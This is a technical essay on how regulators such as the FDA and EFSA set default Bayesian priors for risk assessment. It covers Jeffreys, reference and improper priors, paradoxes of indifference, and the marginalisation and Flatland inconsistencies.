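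These requirements fit the view that a prior is a rule, but the FDA does not apply that view throughout. If a company wants the agency to accept a posterior probability as stated, the prior must accurately summarise the evidence available before the trial. An arbitrary convention would not be enough, however well it performed in simulations.

The FDA announced the draft on 12 January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 March, before it began work on a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, and companies may use another approach that satisfies the law.

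### Default priors for benchmark doses

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food for the European Union, sets default priors. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) explains how EFSA's experts should estimate a benchmark dose, the dose that causes a chosen small increase in harm. For effects that an animal either has or lacks, such as a tumour, the default increase is 10 per cent of the animals that would otherwise have been unaffected. Assessors usually set safe intakes from the lower bound of the estimate. There is a 5 per cent posterior probability that the true benchmark dose is below this bound.

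The method fits eight types of curve to such data and gives them equal prior weight. It uses flat or nearly flat priors over wide ranges for the background rate of harm and the benchmark dose. Another parameter, d, affects the steepness of each curve. Because the computation can otherwise fail, More and colleagues chose the prior for d "to technically stabilise the fitting" rather than to represent an expert's belief or a lack of knowledge.

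A default prior can still affect a safe intake. In one of the eight models, the extra risk at dose x is 1 − exp(−bxᵈ). Suppose that 100 mg of a chemical causes an extra risk of 50 per cent and that nobody has tested a lower dose. The benchmark dose is then 100 × 0.152^(1/d) mg, which is 39 mg if d is 2, 15 mg if d is 1, and 2.3 mg if d is 0.5. The experiment gives no reason to prefer any of these answers, so the prior on d largely determines the lower bound on the benchmark dose. In the minutes EFSA (2024) published of a meeting with its Dutch critics, the prior probability that d is below 1 is 15 per cent. It is 5 per cent in the US Environmental Protection Agency's models for such data.

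The guidance is mandatory for EFSA's own panels and units, but the defaults can be rebutted. Assessors can replace the flat priors with informative ones from earlier experiments or from experts, as long as they document their reasons and do not select the evidence subjectively. They must decide before the analysis whether to do this. More and colleagues advise against adding an informative prior afterwards to narrow an estimate that turned out too uncertain.

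The critics came from the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM). They did not object to Bayesian methods, but they complained that the guidance was unclear about how EFSA had derived the prior on d and how users should check its influence. They also thought that the prior reflected a mistaken choice of scale, since toxicologists compare doses by their ratios. EFSA's representatives cited a technical report with simulations. In one example with 1,000 simulated datasets, intervals from the older method, which uses no prior, missed the true benchmark dose 40 per cent of the time, while EFSA's intervals always included it. This is good evidence that the older method can fail badly, but a prior will do well in simulations where the true curve has a shape that it favours. The meeting, in December 2023, ended without agreement, and the two sides later agreed to close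 the formal dispute once the minutes were public.

EFSA does not appear to have revised the guidance since, but work on the priors has continued. In February 2026 EFSA published *Compilation of NTP and published dose‐response data*, which describes a new repository of informative priors and concludes that users need more guidance on them. A follow-up project at Hasselt University in Belgium, *Informative priors for benchmark dose modelling*, aims to make such priors more biologically meaningful. International agreement of the kind Jeffreys wanted is still not close. Methods and tools still differ, according to HESI's announcement of an April 2026 webinar, *Benchmark Dose Modelling for Risk Assessment* (2026).

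### Who may set the costs

A wrong approval mostly harms the people exposed to the product, while a wrong refusal harms the developer and anyone who would have benefited. A legislature, or an agency that answers to one, has the authority to trade these harms against each other, but developers and statisticians do not. This is the best reason to make the default a public rule rather than leave it to each assessor.

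Neither agency has published such a trade-off. The FDA mentions that a company could choose success criteria that minimise the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one. It gives no values for these losses, and companies discuss their criteria with the agency case by case. At EFSA, the trade-off is harder to see. A prior that gives less weight to values of d below 1 tends to raise the lower bound on the benchmark dose, which allows people to consume more of the chemical. EU law assigns scientific assessment to EFSA and leaves decisions about acceptable risk to the European Commission and the member states. The prior on d was chosen for computational reasons, but it affects how much protection people get, so choosing it is partly a decision about acceptable risk.

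### When a convention looks like a finding

According to More and colleagues, one advantage of their method is that its results have a probabilistic interpretation, so that there is a 5 per cent probability that the benchmark dose is below the lower bound. If the prior on d is there to stabilise a computation, that probability depends partly on a choice made for computational reasons, but the reader of a safety assessment sees only the 5 per cent.

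Something similar has happened to one of EFSA's cutoffs. The guidance recommends considering an alternative to the lower bound when the upper bound is more than 50 times higher. In it, More and colleagues adapted this and related cutoffs from American practice and admitted that they "lack a theoretical statistical basis" and that nobody had tested them empirically. Four years later, Aerts et al. (2026), in *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, call the ratio of 50 EFSA's "accuracy criterion". In simulations based on a study of the chemical bisphenol A, 83 per cent of their Bayesian estimates met it, compared with 3 per cent of estimates without priors. But the ratio measures only how narrow an interval is, so a sufficiently narrow prior would always meet the criterion, even if it put the interval in the wrong place.

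A conventional number is most harmful when someone uses it for a decision it was not meant for. Suppose a hospital's old machine fails once in 800 uses, and a possible replacement has completed 600 uses without failure. The uniform prior gives the new machine a failure probability of 1 in 602, so the hospital keeps the old one. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability is 1 in 1,202 and the hospital would switch. A regulator may have chosen the uniform prior to be cautious about approving new machines, but here it could keep patients on a worse machine. Publishing the number as "the failure probability under the licensing rule" would at least warn the hospital that it was meant for a different decision.

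### Who rebuts the default

Applicants know more about their products than the regulator does, and they have no reason to challenge a default that understates their risk. Suppose half of all systems fail once in 2,000 uses and the other half three times in 2,000, and the regulator sets the default at the average, 1 in 1,000. The makers of the better systems submit evidence and are assigned 1 in 2,000. The others submit nothing and keep the default. The average of the assigned figures is now a quarter below the true average, even though all the evidence submitted was correct and the default equaled the true average.

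The FDA's draft guards against some of this. A company that borrows outside data should review all the relevant evidence, including evidence against the drug, and explain why it left any source out. But these duties apply only to companies that use an informative prior, so a company whose drug resembles several failed ones can avoid them by choosing a noninformative prior. The FDA considers scepticism natural in such a case, but it only suggests a sceptical prior as an option and notes that such priors have not been standard practice.

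Calibration does not solve this problem, because it limits only the share of useless drugs that succeed. The share of successful drugs that are useless also depends on how many drugs in the field work. If half of them work and trials detect 90 per cent of those, fewer than 3 per cent of successes are false at the usual error rate. If only one drug in ten works, the share is 20 per cent. A default that ignores past failures helps companies most in fields where drugs fail most often.

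A regulator can reduce selective rebuttal by setting the default near the bad end of the plausible range. If the default were three failures in 2,000 uses, the makers of better systems would still come forward, and the default would be correct for the half that stayed silent. This is also a reason for a pessimistic prior that does not depend on how harmful accidents are. But such a default puts a heavier burden on small developers, who may have a good system but not the money to prove it. It also works only if evidence could displace it. For an AI catastrophe that has never happened, a default that the rules allow developers to rebut may be impossible to rebut in practice.

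Developers and regulators both benefit from stable rules. The American statistician who chaired the meeting between EFSA and RIVM said afterwards that chemical companies want to know "what do I need to do for you to regulate this?" and want the answer to stay the same. But a regulator who never changes the default will keep using it even after evidence shows that it lets through too many bad systems, while frequent changes give applicants a reason to lobby for the prior that suits them.

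## Which quantity the prior is ignorant about

A regulator who writes a default prior into a rule has to name the quantity the prior describes. The same risk can be expressed as a failure probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the chance of getting through a year without an accident. A prior that is flat for one of these is not flat for the others, so an assessor who uses a flat prior to express ignorance about one implicitly claims some knowledge of the others.

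### Wine and water

The mathematician Richard von Mises gave this objection its best-known form, which *Probabilities as Measures of Information* quotes. A glass contains at least as much water as wine and at most twice as much. How probable is it that there is no more than 1.5 times as much water as wine? The ratio of water to wine lies between 1 and 2, and a flat prior on that ratio gives a probability of 1/2. The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/2 and 1, and the same condition requires it to be at least 2/3. A flat prior on this second ratio gives a probability of 2/3. Both answers come from applying indifference to the same information.

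| Quantity with the flat prior | Probability of at most 1.5 parts water to one part wine |
|---|---|
| Water divided by wine | 0.50 |
| Logarithm of either ratio | 0.58 |
| Share of wine in the mixture | 0.60 |
| Wine divided by water | 0.67 |

Nothing in the problem favours water over wine, so we could rule out the two plain ratios, which treat the liquids differently. The logarithm and the share both treat the liquids alike, but they still give different answers. *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox* (Burock, 2005) adds several solutions to an earlier one and concludes that a probability has no meaning apart from the set of possibilities it is defined on. That is probably right, but the assessor must still choose the set.

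The ratio in the glass varies only by a factor of two, so the answers stay close together, but a failure probability p can vary over many powers of ten. The prior probability that a system meets a limit of one in a million is one in a million if the prior is flat in p, and one in three if it is flat in the logarithm of p down to 10⁻⁹. Both priors make strong assumptions. The first assigns a 90 per cent probability to p being above one in ten. The second gives that range the same probability as the range between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸.

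An assessor could also claim ignorance about the chance that the system completes a mission of 1,000 uses, which is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. A flat prior on this chance gives p a Beta(1, 1000) distribution, which is also the posterior that someone with a flat prior on p would reach after 999 uses without a failure. Its mean is 1/1001, so a regulator who approves any system with a mean failure probability under 1 in 1,000 would have to approve this one before it had been used.

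### The Jeffreys prior and the test plan

Jeffreys's rule solves this problem because it gives equivalent priors whether it is applied to p, to the logarithm of p or to the chance of completing a mission. But the prior depends on the rule planned for stopping the test.

When uses are independent, the Fisher information in a whole test is the information in one use, 1/(p(1 − p)), multiplied by the expected number of uses. For a test of fixed length that number is a constant, and the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). For a test that runs until the first failure, the expected number is 1/p, so the information is 1/(p²(1 − p)) and the prior is proportional to

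1/(p√(1 − p)).

This prior puts more weight on small values of p, and it is improper. *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation* (2008) derives Jeffreys priors for many sequential experimental plans.

Suppose two laboratories test identical systems, and each records 1,000 successes and then one failure. The first had planned exactly 1,001 uses, and the second had planned to stop at the first failure. If p is the probability of failure per use, the likelihood is proportional to p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ in both cases, but the Jeffreys prior depends on the testing plan. It gives the first laboratory a posterior of Beta(1.5, 1000.5), with a mean of 1.5/1,002, or about 0.0015. It gives the second Beta(1, 1000.5), with a mean of 1/1,001.5, or about 0.0010. The posteriors differ only because the laboratories would have acted differently with other results.

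This conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence the data provide about a parameter is in the likelihood, so two records with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusion. Frequentist tests routinely violate the principle. In an example from *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an experimenter sees three successes in 12 trials and tests whether the chance of success is at least one half. The p-value is 0.073 if the number of trials was fixed and 0.033 if the plan was to stop at the third success. Bayesians often present their immunity to such plans as an advantage over frequentists, but they lose that immunity when they use the Jeffreys prior. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) notes that Berger, a leading objective Bayesian, has acknowledged the violation.

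(The principle does not make every reason for stopping irrelevant. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) sets out when a stopping rule can be ignored, and the simplest case is a rule that depends only on the recorded data. If an engineer ends a test because the pump has begun to vibrate, the vibration is evidence too, and the likelihood should include it.)

Some objective Bayesians accept the conflict. In 1973 George Box and George Tiao concluded that inferences from the two plans should differ. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) justifies the difference on the grounds that a noninformative prior reflects how much an experiment is expected to reveal about each value of the parameter. A test that runs until failure lasts longer when p is small, so it reveals more about small values. The paper also finds that each plan's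 own prior gives more accurate error rates than the other plan's.

If the second laboratory's failure comes on use N, the plan's own prior gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/N. The true p exceeds this bound in about 5 per cent of tests, as it should. The fixed-length prior gives a bound of about 3.9/N, which is too low in only 2 per cent of tests.

Another reply, made in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), is that the Jeffreys prior does not express real prior opinion, as its dependence on the stopping rule shows. According to the paper, people choose it for properties such as invariance and good error rates. This removes the contradiction, but an assessor who accepts this reply cannot then present the posterior as what a reasonable person should believe about the system.

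Both replies assume there was a plan. Nobody decides in advance how many hours a fleet of aircraft will fly before a regulator asks about its safety, and a developer who did have a plan may misreport it. If the second laboratory had reached 1,000 uses without a failure and the regulator had asked for a figure then, none could have been calculated from the laboratory's prior, because the posterior would still be improper. A more realistic plan is to stop after 1,000 uses or at the first failure, whichever comes first. If there are no failures, the posterior mean under this plan is about 0.0004, compared with 0.0005 when the number of uses is fixed.

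A regulator could require the fixed-length prior for every record. The regulator could then no longer claim that the prior comes from the actual experiment, but this matters little, because the two laboratories' estimates differ by a factor of only 1.5 after one failure and by about 5 per cent after ten. How an assessor divides a system into parts can matter far more.

### A system and its parts

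Suppose a system has ten parts that fail independently, and it fails if any one of them does. It completes 1,000 missions that exercise every part, and nothing fails. An assessor who puts a uniform prior on the failure probability of the whole system gets a posterior mean of 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent per mission. A second assessor puts a uniform prior on each part. Each part then has a mean of 1/1,002, and the chance that at least one fails on the next mission is

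1 − (1001/1002)¹⁰ = 0.0099,

or about 1 per cent. With a hundred parts it would be 9.5 per cent.

The averages differ because each uniform prior adds one imaginary failure, so the second assessor, who starts with ten, gives the system one chance in 1,024 of completing its first mission. After the thousand missions, the first assessor is 95 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 0.003, while the second is 99.9 per cent sure that it is above that.

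Switching to the Jeffreys prior halves both means but leaves their ratio at ten. The Jeffreys rule gives consistent results when an assessor changes the scale of a parameter, but not when the assessor changes the list of parameters. A developer who wants a low estimate can therefore model the system as a single component. Software has no clear division into components, since one program could count as one or as thousands.

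One remedy is to divide a single imaginary failure equally among the ten parts, which returns the estimate for the system to about 0.1 per cent. But the same valve in a machine with three parts would get a third of an imaginary failure, so its estimated failure probability would depend on how many parts the machine has.

Atwood's constrained prior does better because its mean comes from outside knowledge. If engineers expect the system to fail once in 1,000 missions and each part once in 10,000, the prior on the system and the priors on the parts start with the same expected failure rate for the system. After 1,000 missions without a failure, the prior on the system gives a system failure probability of about 0.0003, and the priors on the parts give about 0.0008. The two estimates differ by a factor of two and a half, compared with ten without the outside knowledge.

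### Different priors for different questions

A reference prior depends on which parameter the assessor cares about, so someone who asks about one valve and then about the whole plant may need two priors for the same data. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, explain why one prior often cannot serve for both. In one of their examples, someone measures many unknown quantities once each, with a standard error of 1. A flat prior works well for each quantity alone, but not for the average of their squares. As the number of quantities grows, the posterior mean for that average approaches the true value plus 2, and the posterior narrows around this wrong value. Measurement noise inflates the squares by 1 on average, and the posterior variance of each quantity adds another 1.

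Using a separate reference prior for each question has its own drawback, because the answers may be inconsistent with each other. Another of their examples can be read as a database of three incidents with 1,000 possible causes, where one cause accounts for two incidents and another for the third. For any single cause with x of the n incidents, the reference posterior for its share is Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2), with mean (x + 1/2)/(n + 1). Each of the 998 causes that have never occurred gets a mean share of 0.5/4, or 12.5 per cent, and the mean shares of all 1,000 causes add up to about 126 instead of 1.

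Applying Jeffreys's rule to all the causes at once gives shares that do add up to 1, but it adds half an imaginary incident to every cause. The 500 imaginary incidents swamp the three real ones. The two causes on record together get a probability of 4/503, or 0.8 per cent, of being behind the next incident. Berger and colleagues say that they know of no multivariable example in which they would recommend this prior. (This is too strong, since their own method produces the same prior when each parameter has separate data.)

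They examine three ways to find one overall prior:

- If the reference prior is the same whichever parameter is of interest, use it. When each part has its own data, this common prior is the product of the parts' separate priors.
- Otherwise, choose a family of candidate priors and find the one whose answers are closest, on average, to the separate reference answers. In the incident example this adds about 1/1,000 of an incident to each cause. The recorded causes then get probabilities of about 50 and 25 per cent, and the remaining 25 per cent is spread over the causes not yet seen.
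- Alternatively, use a hierarchical model, as for rocket launches, and put the reference prior on the distribution that the parameters share.

The common prior sometimes works for the whole as well as the parts. For example, if a structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength, and both follow exponential distributions, the common prior for the average load and average strength is also the reference prior for the structure's reliability. But the common prior does not help with the ten parts, because it is a Jeffreys prior on each part and puts the system's failure probability at 0.5 per cent, ten times the figure from a Jeffreys prior on the whole system. The hierarchical approach suits ten similar parts better, but ten clean records give little evidence about how much the parts differ, so the answer would depend largely on the top-level prior.

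In a published comment, Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015) called the paper "more of a brainstorming" than a general solution, and objected that its methods need several arbitrary inputs. The second method, for example, requires a family of candidates and a weight for the importance of each parameter. Berger, Bernardo, and Sun agreed in their rejoinder (2015), having concluded after years of work that they would not find the general solution. They recommend a common reference prior where one exists, and otherwise a hierarchical model if a natural one is available. Deciding which parameters and structures are "natural" requires the kind of judgement that a formal rule was supposed to replace.

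### When a symmetry can decide

A symmetry in the problem could settle which quantity should get the flat prior. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from the requirement that an assessor with the same information in two problems should assign the same prior in both. He then looks for transformations that turn a problem into an equivalent one, and for a prior that these transformations leave unchanged. The method is called transformation groups because mathematicians call such a set of transformations a group.

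Take a failure rate λ per hour, and let cλ be the same rate in another unit, with c equal to 24 for failures per day. If the assessor is equally ignorant about both numbers, one function f must serve as the prior for each. Converting between the units then requires

f(λ) = c f(cλ) for every positive c.

Setting λ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the prior must be proportional to 1/λ, which is flat in the logarithm of the rate. For a failure probability p, Jaynes required the prior to stay the same when all odds of failure are multiplied by the same constant. The resulting prior is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is also nearly flat in the logarithm of p when p is small. On this argument, a prior for an unknown risk should express ignorance about the risk's order of magnitude.

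Jeffreys's rule gives a prior proportional to 1/λ for the failure rate λ when a system is run until it fails, but 1/√λ when it is run for a fixed time. The priors differ because fixing the length of the test, say at 1,000 hours, introduces a time scale that running to failure does not.

Jaynes requires the prior for a failure rate λ to have the same formula whether time is measured in hours or days. This is stronger than the uncontroversial requirement that changing units not change a safety assessment, which any prior meets if the assessor converts it properly. Jaynes's condition suits only an assessor who knows nothing that makes one failure a second less plausible than one a century, and every engineer knows more than that about a reactor. Only the prior 1/λ meets the condition, and after a record without failures it leaves an improper posterior, so it gives no answer in the case that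 regulators usually face.

A symmetry also may not always pick out one prior. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand posed a problem that is usually stated as finding the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Different ways of applying indifference give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that the answer should not depend on the circle's orientation, size or position, and that only 1/2 meets all three conditions. He threw straws at a circle on the floor, and the results agreed with 1/2.

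*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) derives all three answers to Bertrand's chord problem from the same three symmetries. If someone throws a long straw and we then move the circle, the straw's line stays where it was, but the midpoint of the chord changes. Requiring that the move makes no difference to the probabilities gives 1/2. If someone instead throws a dart to mark the midpoint and then turns a straw around it until the chord is centred there, moving the circle leaves the midpoint in place but changes the chord, and the same requirement gives 1/4. Spinning a needle to choose a point on the circle, and again to choose a direction, gives 1/3. The symmetries therefore determine the probability only after someone has specified the physical process. Drory concludes that the experiment with straws could not independently confirm Jaynes's analysis,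 because Jaynes had built straw-throwing into his equations.

Some safety problems have a known process with a real symmetry. If one of three identical pumps in identical positions has failed and nobody knows which, each has a 1/3 probability of being the failed one. If hidden faults occur at a constant rate and engineers inspect once a month, a single fault found at an inspection is equally likely to have begun at any moment since the previous inspection. An inspector can also create a symmetry by drawing valves from a batch at random, which gives every possible sample the same probability whatever the supplier intended.

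These symmetries help an assessor assign probabilities to questions of which pump, when in the month, or which valves, but not to the size of the failure probability. A symmetry for that would have to turn a design that fails once in a thousand uses into one that fails once in a million without changing anything the assessor knows, and designs that far apart usually differ in their redundancy, testing and complexity.

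In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel distinguishes two strategies for such paradoxes. One looks for a principle that makes the original question answerable, as Jaynes did. The other treats the question as several questions that share a wording. A regulator can adopt the second strategy by specifying the quantity, the level of the system and the test plan in the rule. If a licence limits accidents per year for a whole plant, it makes sense to put the default prior on the plant's accident rate and allow priors for pumps and valves only if together they imply roughly the same prior for the plant.

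## Whether improper priors contradict themselves

Two of the priors that formal rules give for a failure rate, Jeffreys's 1/√λ and Jaynes's 1/λ, are improper. Statisticians usually accept such a prior as long as the posterior is an ordinary probability distribution. In 1972 Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid showed that even then, two apparently correct calculations can give different posteriors for the same data. Their example became known as the marginalisation paradox, after the step of averaging over a parameter the assessor does not care about.

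### Two pumps and an unknown ratio

A regulator wants to know how much more often pump A fails than pump B. Pump B fails at an unknown rate φ per hour and pump A at θφ per hour, so θ is the ratio of the two rates. Pump A runs for X hours before failing and pump B for Y hours. Both times follow exponential distributions, the standard model for a constant failure rate. The assessor has a proper prior π(θ) for the ratio but knows almost nothing about φ.

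One option is to use only z = Y/X, the ratio of the running times. Doubling both failure rates tends to halve both times and leaves their ratio alone, so the distribution of z depends only on θ. The probability that pump B lasts more than z times as long as pump A is

∫ θφ exp(−θφx) exp(−φzx) dx = θ/(θ + z).

It follows that z has the density θ/(θ + z)², and Bayes' rule gives

π(θ | z) ∝ θπ(θ)/(θ + z)².

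The assessor has not needed a prior on φ. The other option is to use both times, with a flat prior on φ. Their joint density is θφ² exp(−φ(θx + y)), and averaging over φ gives

∫ θφ² exp(−φ(θx + y)) dφ = 2θ/(θx + y)³.

Since y = zx, the denominator is x³(θ + z)³. The factor x³ disappears in rescaling, which leaves

π(θ | x, y) ∝ θπ(θ)/(θ + z)³.

This posterior also depends on the data only through z, but it has a cube where the other has a square.

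Suppose θ is either 1 or 10, with equal prior weight, and the pumps run for the same time, so z = 1. The ratio alone gives the two values weights of 1/4 and 10/121, so the probability that pump A fails ten times as often is about 25 per cent. The full data give weights of 1/8 and 10/1,331, and a probability of about 6 per cent, regardless of how long the pumps ran. An assessor told only that the times were equal would therefore say 25 per cent, while knowing that learning the times would lower the answer to 6 per cent.

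A proper prior cannot produce this result, because the probability given z is then an average of the probabilities given z and X, taken over the possible values of X. If those are all 6 per cent, the probability given z must also be 6 per cent, not 25 per cent.

### How far a better prior helps

In this example a prior proportional to 1/φ removes the conflict. It takes one power of φ out of the integral, which becomes

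∫ θφ exp(−φ(θx + y)) dφ = θ/(θx + y)²,

so the full data also give 25 per cent. Jaynes's symmetry argument recommends this prior for a rate, and Jeffreys's rule agrees when each test runs until a failure. The Jeffreys prior for tests of fixed length, 1/√φ, would give 12 per cent. A regulator who required that version for every record, to stop the answer depending on the test plan, would therefore bring the paradox back.

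In a 1973 paper, Dawid, Stone and James Zidek studied how widely such repairs work. According to Wallstrom's *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, they found that a uniquely determined prior can restore agreement in problems with enough symmetry. But these priors had other faults, and the three concluded that an acceptable general theory was elusive or unachievable.

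*Bayes Theorem for Improper Priors* (Taraldsen and Lindqvist, 2007) revisits one of the original examples of the difficulty. An assessor measures several parts from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and wants to know the coefficient of variation, σ/μ, which describes how uneven the parts are. The usual prior is 1/σ, which also follows from symmetry. With this prior, the posterior for σ/μ depends only on the sample's coefficient of variation, whose distribution depends only on σ/μ. Yet no prior on σ/μ alone gives the same posterior. The same happens with the correlation between two measurements.

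Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, traces this failure to a theorem that Dennis Lindley published in 1958. The full-data posterior in these examples matches a fiducial distribution, which R. A. Fisher designed to give probabilities for a parameter without a prior. Lindley showed that, for a single parameter and a single statistic, a fiducial distribution can be a Bayesian posterior only if the problem is equivalent to measuring an unknown quantity with an error whose distribution is fixed. Inference about the coefficient of variation or the correlation does not meet this condition.

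A prior of 1/σ² would restore agreement about the coefficient of variation, but it makes the credible intervals for the mean too narrow. With five measurements, a 95 per cent interval would contain the true mean only about 92 per cent of the time, compared with exactly 95 per cent under the usual prior. A prior that works well for one parameter can work badly for another, as with reference priors, which change with the parameter of interest.

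### The debate

Lindley gave up improper priors. He had based his 1965 textbook on Alfréd Rényi's theory of probability, which allows infinite total weight. *Improper posteriors are not improper* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2017) quotes his retraction from the discussion of the 1973 paper: "The paradoxes displayed here are too serious to be ignored and impropriety must go." He later argued that statisticians should concentrate on describing their real uncertainty about real quantities. Giving up improper priors removes the contradiction, but it also removes many of the defaults that formal rules supply, so somebody has to provide the missing knowledge.

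Jaynes, who relied on improper priors, thought the 1973 paper by Dawid, Stone and Zidek had done great damage to scientific inference. He held that an improper prior has meaning only as the limit of a sequence of proper ones, and that they had reasoned directly about infinite quantities. He claimed that a careful calculation with limits would show that the two answers came from different prior information. Wallstrom (2007) remarks in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* that nobody appears to have done that calculation.

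Jaynes was right that only the full-data calculation uses a prior on φ. But if this prior were proper and independent of θ, the answer from z alone would be 25 per cent whatever the prior's shape. Jaynes does not explain in his reply why an assessor's ignorance of how often pumps fail in general should be evidence about which of two pumps is worse.

Stone, Dawid and Zidek returned to the example in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, where they said that they now preferred the word "inconsistency", since a paradox is something that a closer look can resolve. They agreed that an improper prior should approximate a proper one, and they tried the proper prior c exp(−cφ), which becomes flatter as c shrinks. The full-data posterior is then proportional to

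θπ(θ)/(c + x(θ + z))³.

If we hold the data fixed and let c go to zero, we again get the cube and the 6 per cent. But a flatter prior also puts more probability on high failure rates, and therefore on short running times. X shrinks in proportion to c, so the ratio X/c has the same distribution however small c is, and c never becomes negligible relative to X. In more than half of the cases with z = 1, the probability that θ is 10 is above 13 per cent, and the average over all cases is 25 per cent.

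They also offered to bet. A computer can draw θ from its agreed prior and then z from its known distribution, which does not involve φ. Among the draws with z close to 1, θ will be 10 about a quarter of the time, so anyone who offered the odds implied by 6 per cent, nearly 17 to 1 against, would lose heavily. This seems decisive in favour of 25 per cent when the prior on θ describes real pumps.

Wallstrom at first made a narrower objection. To get from the answer for both running times to an answer for their ratio alone, one has to average over X, whose total weight is infinite, and Wallstrom pointed out that this amounts to cancelling one infinity against another. His later solution uses a kind of limit that Stone had introduced. Jaynes held the data fixed while the proper priors widened. Stone instead required the approximation to be good on average over the data that each proper prior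 predicts:

∫ [ ∫ |πₙ(θ | x) − π(θ | x)| dθ ] mₙ(x) dx → 0.

Here πₙ(θ | x) is the posterior from the n-th proper prior, mₙ(x) is the distribution of the data under that prior, and π(θ | x) is the proposed limit.

Wallstrom works through an example from Stone that shows the difference. An instrument measures θ with a standard error of 1, and the improper prior is exp(θ), which rises without limit. Normal priors with mean n and variance n approximate it near zero, but the approximation is good only for measurements that are very unlikely under the normal prior. If n is 100 and the measurement is 0, the posterior mean is 0.99 under the normal prior and 1 under the improper one. Under the normal prior, however, the measurement will probably be near 100, and a measurement of 100 gives posterior means of 100 and 101.

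Posteriors that meet Stone's condition still meet it after marginalisation, so they cannot produce the paradox. Such posteriors exist for a single unknown rate, where they agree with the usual answers from the prior 1/λ, but they appear not to exist for many problems with several related parameters. Wallstrom's solution therefore identifies some improper priors that are safe to use, but gives objective Bayesians no default for many of the harder problems.

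The Norwegian statisticians instead changed the rules of probability. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) allows total weight to be infinite, but lets an assessor condition only on a quantity whose possible values can be divided into a list of sets that each have finite weight. With a flat prior on φ, both θ = 10 and every interval of values of z have infinite weight. The assessor therefore cannot condition on z alone, and getting the answer of 25 per cent requires starting from a proper prior on θ and a model for z only. Lindqvist and Taraldsen call the agreement under 1/φ a coincidence, since z still has infinite weight everywhere. This seems too dismissive, because the prior 1/φ, unlike the flat prior, also passes Stone's test.

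Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist go further, using Rényi's theory, which treats conditional probabilities as basic. In this theory an improper prior stands for a family of ordinary distributions, one for each region of finite weight. A flat prior on φ, for example, means that if φ lies between 1 and 3, it is equally likely to be above or below 2. They prove that one can then condition on any data, and argue that Lindley's original view was correct.

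Their theory is mathematically consistent, but it does not settle which number the regulator should use. Under the flat prior, the probability that θ is 10 is 25 per cent given z = 1 and any value of φ, but 6 per cent given z = 1 and any value of X. Both are correct in the theory because they condition on different quantities. A regulator who knows X but not φ would report 6 per cent and would still lose the bets.

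### Strong inconsistency

Stone studied this kind of conflict and called it strong inconsistency. It occurs when a probability has one value whatever the parameter is and a different value whatever the data are. His best-known example is Flatland, from 1976, which Druilhet (2017) restates in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*.

A die has four faces, marked a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Someone throws it many times and writes the results in a row, but erases both letters whenever a result is the inverse of the letter before it. The remaining row is θ. One more throw under the same rule turns θ into x, and a statistician who sees only x has to guess θ.

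Unless θ is empty, three of the four faces lengthen it and one shortens it. So whatever θ is, the last throw lengthened the row with a probability of at least 3/4, and the natural guess for θ is x without its last letter. A flat prior over all rows leads to the opposite conclusion. Any non-empty x could have come from four rows, namely x without its last letter and three rows that are one letter longer than x. Each produces x with probability 1/4, so under the flat prior each has a posterior probability of 1/4. Whatever x is, the statistician therefore concludes that the row probably became shorter. A bookmaker who trusted this posterior would offer three to one against a lengthening and lose at least three bets in four.

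Druilhet attributes the conflict to how fast the number of rows grows with length. Each length has three times as many rows as the one before, so a flat prior over rows strongly favours long rows. A prior that is flat over lengths, and then over the rows of each length, is also improper, but with it both calculations give 3/4 for all but the shortest rows. Infinite total weight is therefore not enough on its own to cause the conflict.

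A flat prior on a failure rate favours high rates in a similar way, since each tenfold range of rates gets ten times the weight of the range below it. This prior can cause strong inconsistency even with a single system. Suppose a system with failure rate φ runs until it fails after x hours. Whatever φ is, the chance that the system fails before its mean lifetime, 1/φ, is 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. With a flat prior on φ, the posterior probability of the same event is 1 − 2/e, or 26 per cent, whatever x is. With the prior 1/φ, the posterior probability is also 63 per cent.

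### Posteriors that stay improper

The prior 1/φ does well in all these examples, but each includes an observed failure. If a system with failure rate λ has run for t hours without failing, the prior 1/λ leads to a posterior proportional to exp(−λt)/λ, which has infinite weight near zero. Jaynes's prior for a failure probability, 1/(p(1 − p)), which statisticians call the Haldane prior, also leads to a posterior with infinite total weight if the system has never failed or has failed every time.

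Most Bayesians say that no inference is possible when the posterior is improper. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, disagree, because a record with no failures still makes high failure rates less plausible, while leaving the relative weights of very low rates almost unchanged. The improper posterior can also serve as the prior for later data. If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing and then fails once in the next 1,000, updating after each period or once on the whole record gives the same posterior, Gamma(1, 2000), with a mean of one failure per 2,000 hours.

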